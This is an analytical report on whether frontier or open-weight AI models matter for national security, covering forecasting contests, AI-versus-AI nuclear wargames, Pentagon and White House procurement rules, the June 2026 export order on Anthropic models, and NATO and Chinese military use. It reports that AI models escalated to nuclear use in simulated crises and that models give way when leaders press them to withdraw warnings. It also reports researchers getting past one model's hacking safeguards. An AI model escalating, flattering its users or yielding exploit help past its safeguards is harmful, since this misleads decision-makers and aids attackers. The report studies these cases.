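Forecasting is the part of strategic analysis that outsiders can measure best, because events settle who was right. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs contests between AI bots and ten of its professional forecasters. In spring 2026 it combined the forecasts of ten leading bots and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

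100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026. On average, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did in mid-2025, and 0.3% less a year later. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

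A second benchmark supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute adjusts for this gap but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Metaculus avoids the problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time.

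Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. In a post on a forecasting forum, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August had reliably beaten the price they were given. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price. Governments trying to learn a rival's secret plans usually have no such price to start from.

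The contests also give a rough comparison of open and closed models. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt. The scores below use a similar logarithmic scale but compare these bots only with one another:

| Model | Type | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | Closed | 11.3 | 7.2–15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | Closed | 8.9 | 6.4–11.5 |
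| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Closed | 8.6 | 5.1–12.1 |
| o3 | Closed | 8.5 | 5.2–11.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | Open-weight | 7.2 | 3.8–10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | Open-weight | 5.9 | 1.8–10.0 |
| GPT-5.1, standard reasoning | Closed | 4.6 | 1.3–7.8 |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored about four points below the leader, GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 gave a 60% chance to an event that then happened, a model four points worse would typically have given it between 57% and 58%. Few decisions depend on a difference that small. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by more than its lead over DeepSeek. Newer models were not clearly better, since GPT-5.2 scored about the same as o3, which is eight months older.

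The gap looks wider on the leaderboard that Metaculus updates daily, which uses a different score. In mid-2026, Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gave scores of 19.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5 to the open-weight Kimi K2 and 10.1 to DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2 was still ahead of two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. But Opus 4.5, the top model on this list, finished outside the top twelve of Metaculus's own bots in the spring contest, so even a few hundred questions aren't enough to rank models reliably. Neither comparison includes Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so the gap at the end of 2026 is unknown.

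The bots that rival professional forecasters don't just prompt a model; they also search the news, break questions into parts and combine several forecasts. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which used GPT-5.1, came only 18th of 173 in the spring. After an earlier contest, Metaculus concluded that this surrounding software makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems. Open-weight models usually trail frontier models by no more than that, so an open-weight model inside a good system might forecast about as well as a frontier model on its own. It is less certain that such a system could match the professionals, since the ten best-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a newer OpenAI model for at least part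 of their final forecast.

An agency would also struggle to tell which of two good systems was better. Judging by how much scores varied in the spring contest, it would need about 2,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of one point, and about 26 for a lead of ten points. But in a crisis, leaders may have only one question, and if a system gives a 70% chance of war and no war follows, that does not show the system was wrong.

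Leaders also tend to ask how a rival would react to a certain step, such as sending an aircraft carrier. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks researchers have yet to show AI can do well. They are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. If the carrier stays at home, nobody learns whether the forecast about sending it was right.

### Nuclear crises between AI models

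Simulated crises let researchers observe how models judge an opponent's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action and announced what it intended to do. Both sides then secretly and simultaneously chose their actual moves from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

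In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or showed off its nuclear forces. Panda and Reddie report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 won only three of its six games against Claude Sonnet 4, although it is seven months newer and much better on general tests. It lost all three open-ended games and won all three that had a deadline. Against both rivals together, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of the eight with deadlines. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

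Winning is also a poor measure of good advice. A player won by gaining ground or knocking the opponent out, and could do so by taking a risk of nuclear war that a sensible government would do almost anything to avoid.

The predictions are more useful evidence because the game recorded what the opponent did next. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, on a scale that reaches 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's were off by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the models made some of their worst mistakes when the stakes were highest. In the last turn of one game, Gemini expected its opponent to make an all-out conventional effort, because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead, and one of the game's random accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war.

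Gemini read the record correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as human analysts also do. A better model might make this mistake less often, but these games can't show that because they included only one model from each company. The opponents were also AI models, and skill at predicting another model may not carry over to predicting a human leader.

### How the set-up changes the result

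Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by AI models provide evidence about the models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials often question the credibility of those threats in private, but such discussions rarely reach the training data. If the training data is the cause, a more capable model trained on the same texts could have the same bias.

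League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, offer another explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the AI players set their own aims and found ways to avoid war. They did so again in the second, after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

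League and Dawson's players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying the goals and the type of move separately. Repetition alone would not be enough, because a model with a built-in bias will show it in every run.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis exercise held at George Mason University in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Wolfe reports that the AI combined naval pressure, energy cuts, legal claims and propaganda well enough to divide the allies on how to respond. The AI was unusually restrained.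 It never made a direct nuclear threat, and experts on Russia found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin.

The instructions explain much of this. They penalised escalation, and they described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's appetite for risk. A newer model would probably have avoided some of the factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to it. But it would still have had to infer what the instructions left out, and the organisers could not have proved that its version of Russia was more accurate. Wolfe says that validating such behaviour is inherently difficult, and the reviewers sometimes had widely different concerns.

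Depending on the set-up, then, AI players used nuclear weapons in almost every game, in none, or only after one side received an explicit goal. The wording of a question can likewise determine the answer when an analyst asks a model what a rival will do. The language may matter as well. League and Dawson cite research showing that models give more favourable answers about a government that controls its country's press when asked in that country's language. An analyst who asks about the Kremlin in Russian may therefore get a milder answer than one who asks in English.

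A model can also repeat familiar history instead of analyzing the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier. Predicting a rival's next move matters most when that move breaks with the past, and a model that repeats the historical pattern will miss it.

None of these experiments measured whether leaders make better decisions with a model's advice. Measuring this would require giving people advice from different models in the same crisis and having judges assess their decisions.

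### Secret information and willing listeners

Secret information can easily matter more than a better model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in ten of a rival's large military exercises is cover for an attack. A weaker model finds a pattern in public satellite images that is twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 18%. A stronger model finds a pattern that is three times as likely, which raises it to 25%. An intercepted order that is twenty times as likely before an attack would raise it from 10% to 69%, whichever model reads it. Public evidence is often ambiguous because rivals deliberately make it so.

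The agency also has to be able to use the model with classified material. League and Dawson note that keeping this material on local machines usually means giving up the newest models, as it has at Los Alamos. An open-weight model with access to the intercepts is likely to be more useful than a frontier model without it.

League and Dawson add that knowing which AI models a rival's advisers use could help predict the rival's decisions. As with traps for attacking agents, this is easiest if the rival uses an open-weight model. The model's answers would be only a rough guide, because the model would lack the rival's instructions and secret reports.

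A correct warning is useful only if leaders act on it. In 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Suppose a weaker model detects 70 of 100 real threats and a stronger one detects 80, but leaders act on only half of the warnings. They would act on 40 threats with the stronger model and 35 with the weaker one. If they trusted the weaker model enough to act on 60% of its warnings, they would act on 42. The tendency to give way that the War College examiners noticed makes this problem worse, because a leader who doesn't want to hear a warning can get the model to withdraw it.

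A better model could help most with judgement, since all the models in these tests were weak at it. A model much better than its rivals at reading intentions could be very valuable in a crisis, even if its lead lasted only a few months. But leaders would have little reason to trust it over their own advisers until it had a record of being right. Metaculus scores bots on about 300 questions every four months. At that pace, proving a one-point lead would take almost three years, and open-weight models would have overtaken the leading model long before then.

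## What armed forces and governments choose to use and to restrict

Armed forces and governments can test AI models on secret data and watch how they perform in real operations. Their decisions about which models to buy, share or withhold are therefore some evidence of how much they value a lead of a few months. If officials accept a higher price or worse terms to get the newest model for a task, they presumably expect it to do that task better.

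Officials' choices are imperfect evidence of which tasks need the most capable models, because officials have other motives too. A minister may want the best-known model for prestige, a buyer may believe the seller's claims, and a security adviser may restrict a model for fear of being blamed after an attack. Officials are also limited to the models they can get. The Chinese military cannot order Anthropic's models for its isolated networks, so its use of Chinese models does not show that it considers them just as good.

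### The Pentagon's thirty-day rule

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made the strongest official commitment to frontier models. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) says it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". It wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Managers who buy AI systems must also make sure they can replace parts "at commercial velocity" without the original contractor's help.

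Even if the Pentagon met this deadline, its forces would not always have the best model on sale. If a new model took the lead every 90 days and the Pentagon always needed the full 30 days to deploy it, its forces would have the best model on sale two-thirds of the time. They would be further behind any unreleased models, because the 30 days start only when a model goes on sale.

The rule is little help in identifying which tasks need the best model, because it covers nearly everything. The strategy's seven flagship projects range from planning campaigns and carrying out strikes to automating office work, and one is meant to give AI to all three million military and civilian staff. Someone drafting a routine letter would get the newest model as soon as someone planning an air campaign. The strategy also lists two decades of combat data among America's main advantages, but calls this advantage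 "meaningless" if developers and operators can't exploit it.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". He also gave the armed forces and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures and close the gap between the models they use and those the public can buy. This implies that ordinary subscribers often had better models than soldiers and intelligence analysts.

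The memorandum does not require frontier models for every job. Agencies may adapt open-source models, or build their own where a commercial product is unsuitable. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. Holding a model's weights protects a government against this much better than a contract does, whether the government downloaded the weights or received them privately, as Los Alamos did with o3.

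### The break with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon was willing to risk losing one of the best suppliers to keep control over how it uses AI. It designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The January strategy had already called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and for "any lawful use" clauses in Pentagon AI contracts within 180 days.

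The Council on Foreign Relations, as cited by Fudan University, directly links this dispute to the memorandum's rule against letting companies disable a system. Officials apparently valued unrestricted use more than the advantage of Anthropic's models over the next best. Pride or a wish to make an example of Anthropic may also have influenced them.

The Pentagon had other suppliers. It planned to put Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's AI company, on both classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, and OpenAI had a contract to provide its models through the cloud. There seems to be no public account of how long it took to replace Claude or which tasks suffered, so the effect of the switch has to be estimated from tests.

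Those tests suggest that the loss from switching models depended on the task. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored about the same in MA-Bench, so a headquarters that switched would probably not have noticed a difference in its briefs. The loss could have been larger for writing exploits, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. The Pentagon was also replacing one closed model with another, which is easier than moving to an open-weight model several months behind.

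Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations, testing and sharing information about threats. Open-weight models have recently taken three to seven months to catch up with closed ones, so a year is longer than it takes to find an equally capable model. An agency also needs time to move its data, adapt its software and retrain its staff.

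### The June export order

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that allies were using, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which blocks many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

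On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept selling its less powerful ones. According to legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the government had never before enforced export controls to stop people from using a model that stayed on its developer's machines. Earlier controls had covered chips and copies of weights.

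The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

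If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese model, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this. Officials may have cared less about the flaws in the report than about what else an attacker could get from Fable 5 with the same technique, although Anthropic says it did not unlock the model's strongest hacking abilities. The order is good evidence that officials feared a frontier model's hacking skills, but weaker evidence that they had measured how far those skills exceeded what was freely available.

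The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). According to Bove, the group consisted of over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when more of the company's American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

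Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, in return for a more predictable process. American agencies can therefore start testing a model before its public release, which lengthens the lead they could have over users of open-weight models.

### What allied users lost

There is little evidence that the withdrawal did much practical harm to allied users. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Chandler (2026) says in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that British and European companies that had started using it probably had to go back to earlier models. Chandler's main source, the head of the British cloud company Civo, says only that organisations "may have experienced operational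 disruption", even though his company would gain from a move away from American suppliers.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop mid-task. They also say the danger to national security lies in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. No ally seems to have reported a military or intelligence operation that failed for lack of either model.

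The episode was also only a mild test of what allies lose without the most capable models. Allied users could still use other American closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so nobody had to fall back on open-weight models. A longer ban covering every American developer would show much more about that loss.

The loss of trust was greater. The order at first made no exception for allies, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. According to Tom's Hardware, France later cited the withdrawal when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo,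 in case Washington used it.

A European frontier model would be harder to build than Galileo because it would need constant replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend guaranteed access to foreign models, domestic computing power, and open-weight models as insurance. They note that relying on open-weight models also means depending on China, which could stop its companies from publishing future ones. Countries would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier each month.

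### NATO and European cyber agencies

Five months after the export order, NATO and several European governments were using an American developer's closed models for cyber defence. OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026, in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, that NATO's core institutions had access to its cybersecurity models. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that these are the company's most advanced models for cybersecurity. NATO's use has reached 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 runs of the length AISI allowed each model on its cyber ranges.

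*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, and that Ukraine uses OpenAI's programme to defend civilian infrastructure. France takes part even though its president had recently warned against relying on such models. French officials apparently judged that the models were useful enough for cyber defence to justify the risk of losing access to them.

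The agencies have some results to support that judgement. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, all of which now have fixes. In a wider review of 27 software projects that used several frontier models, the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's response team used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a common brand of network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices. The manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen.

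None of these projects compared OpenAI's models with an open-weight model, so they show that frontier models are useful for this work but not that they are necessary. GLM-5.1 and smaller models have also found real flaws when run with a good harness. OpenAI published the figures and benefits if more governments sign up. NATO has not settled the question either. Dylan Browne, who heads the agency that manages NATO's access, said experience with the models would help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions".

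### Weaker models on isolated networks

Other buyers have accepted weaker models in return for control. American military contractors have tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on isolated computers even though it trailed its rivals. In CAISI's late-2025 comparison, it solved far fewer Cybench problems than GPT-5. That difference may not matter for translating documents or answering questions about a manual. The contractors sell software for isolated computers, so they benefit if their customers decide a weaker model is good enough.

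Agencies have reasons besides secrecy to use open-weight models on classified networks. They can train the models on their own documents, keep using the same version for years, and remove refusals that interfere with lawful work. A closed model can offer some of this if the developer agrees to provide it.

American forces that choose open weights face a further disadvantage because the law restricts which models they can use. Congress has banned the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, The Cipher Brief reports. If they also avoid other Chinese models, they have to use American open-weight models, which by Raschka's December measurement are about six months behind the frontier instead of three. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China conclude in a report that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with China's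 at the price and performance buyers want.

The two committees worry about how Chinese models behave and how secure they are, which ordinary testing may not reveal. The ban does not mean that officials think DeepSeek's models are too weak. The committees want the government to keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. Their Republican leaders are campaigning for these restrictions, so they have a reason to stress how dangerous and how capable Chinese models are.

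### What the Chinese military has asked for

The House report, published in November 2026, uses purchasing records to show how China's armed forces plan to use AI. The table combines the notices described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) with one from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, dated March 2025:

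| Date | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | Cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Writing software and building agents without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
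| 10 July 2026 | Cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek |

The July cyber range is the most interesting case because GLM-5.2 was available by then and, in AISI's tests, was clearly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at attacking networks. If the Chinese military had thought it needed the best model it could get for this job, it would probably have asked for GLM-5.2. But a range is for training people, and a moderately good attacker may be enough for that. The buyers may also have written the notice before GLM-5.2 came out, or preferred DeepSeek because it costs much less to run.

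These records show what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a real operation in which it used DeepSeek. They are also a small sample. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of notices asking for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. The most sensitive units are unlikely to advertise what they need. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the military had very likely also used American models, including some from Meta and OpenAI, and was probably concentrating on models trained further for intelligence work.

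Chinese forces may also have access to models before their weights are published. The committees report that people associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the Chinese military visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, several times, most recently in August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing its weights. The committees have only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, and they do not say what the visitors discussed. But if Z.ai shares models with the military early, the military is less far behind than the published lag suggests.

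The committees also say people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their evidence is Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview, which was five months older. But five months is hardly different from six, and Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3. A better reason for concern is that a model can be dangerous whatever its lag. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are", and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to cyber attacks.

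The committees give an example from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

### The tasks officials single out

Officials have acted as if the newest models were special in two areas, cyber operations and codebreaking. The American government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and restored Mythos 5 first to cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. European governments accepted renewed dependence on an American company for cyber defence. The NSA asked developers to pause their research on codebreaking.

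Officials ask in general terms for the newest models for planning, intelligence analysis and weapons research, but they often use older ones, as the Army War College and Los Alamos did. Contracts, security rules or installation can delay the adoption of a newer model, so the use of an older one does not show that anyone tested the newer model and found it unnecessary.

Officials may favour cyber operations partly because the results are easy to see. Ondrejka, whose company sells military planning software, points out that a cyber failure visibly takes servers down, while a planning model's confident but wrong assessment of an enemy's options can go unnoticed until a crisis. A minister can therefore learn within weeks that a new model finds more software flaws, but has no similar way to learn that it writes better plans.

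In the June memorandum, Trump asked for a roadmap that includes a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. The range could compare frontier and open-weight models on secret planning and intelligence problems. Without one, officials choosing a model for these tasks must rely largely on its general reputation, its results in other fields and the seller's claims.
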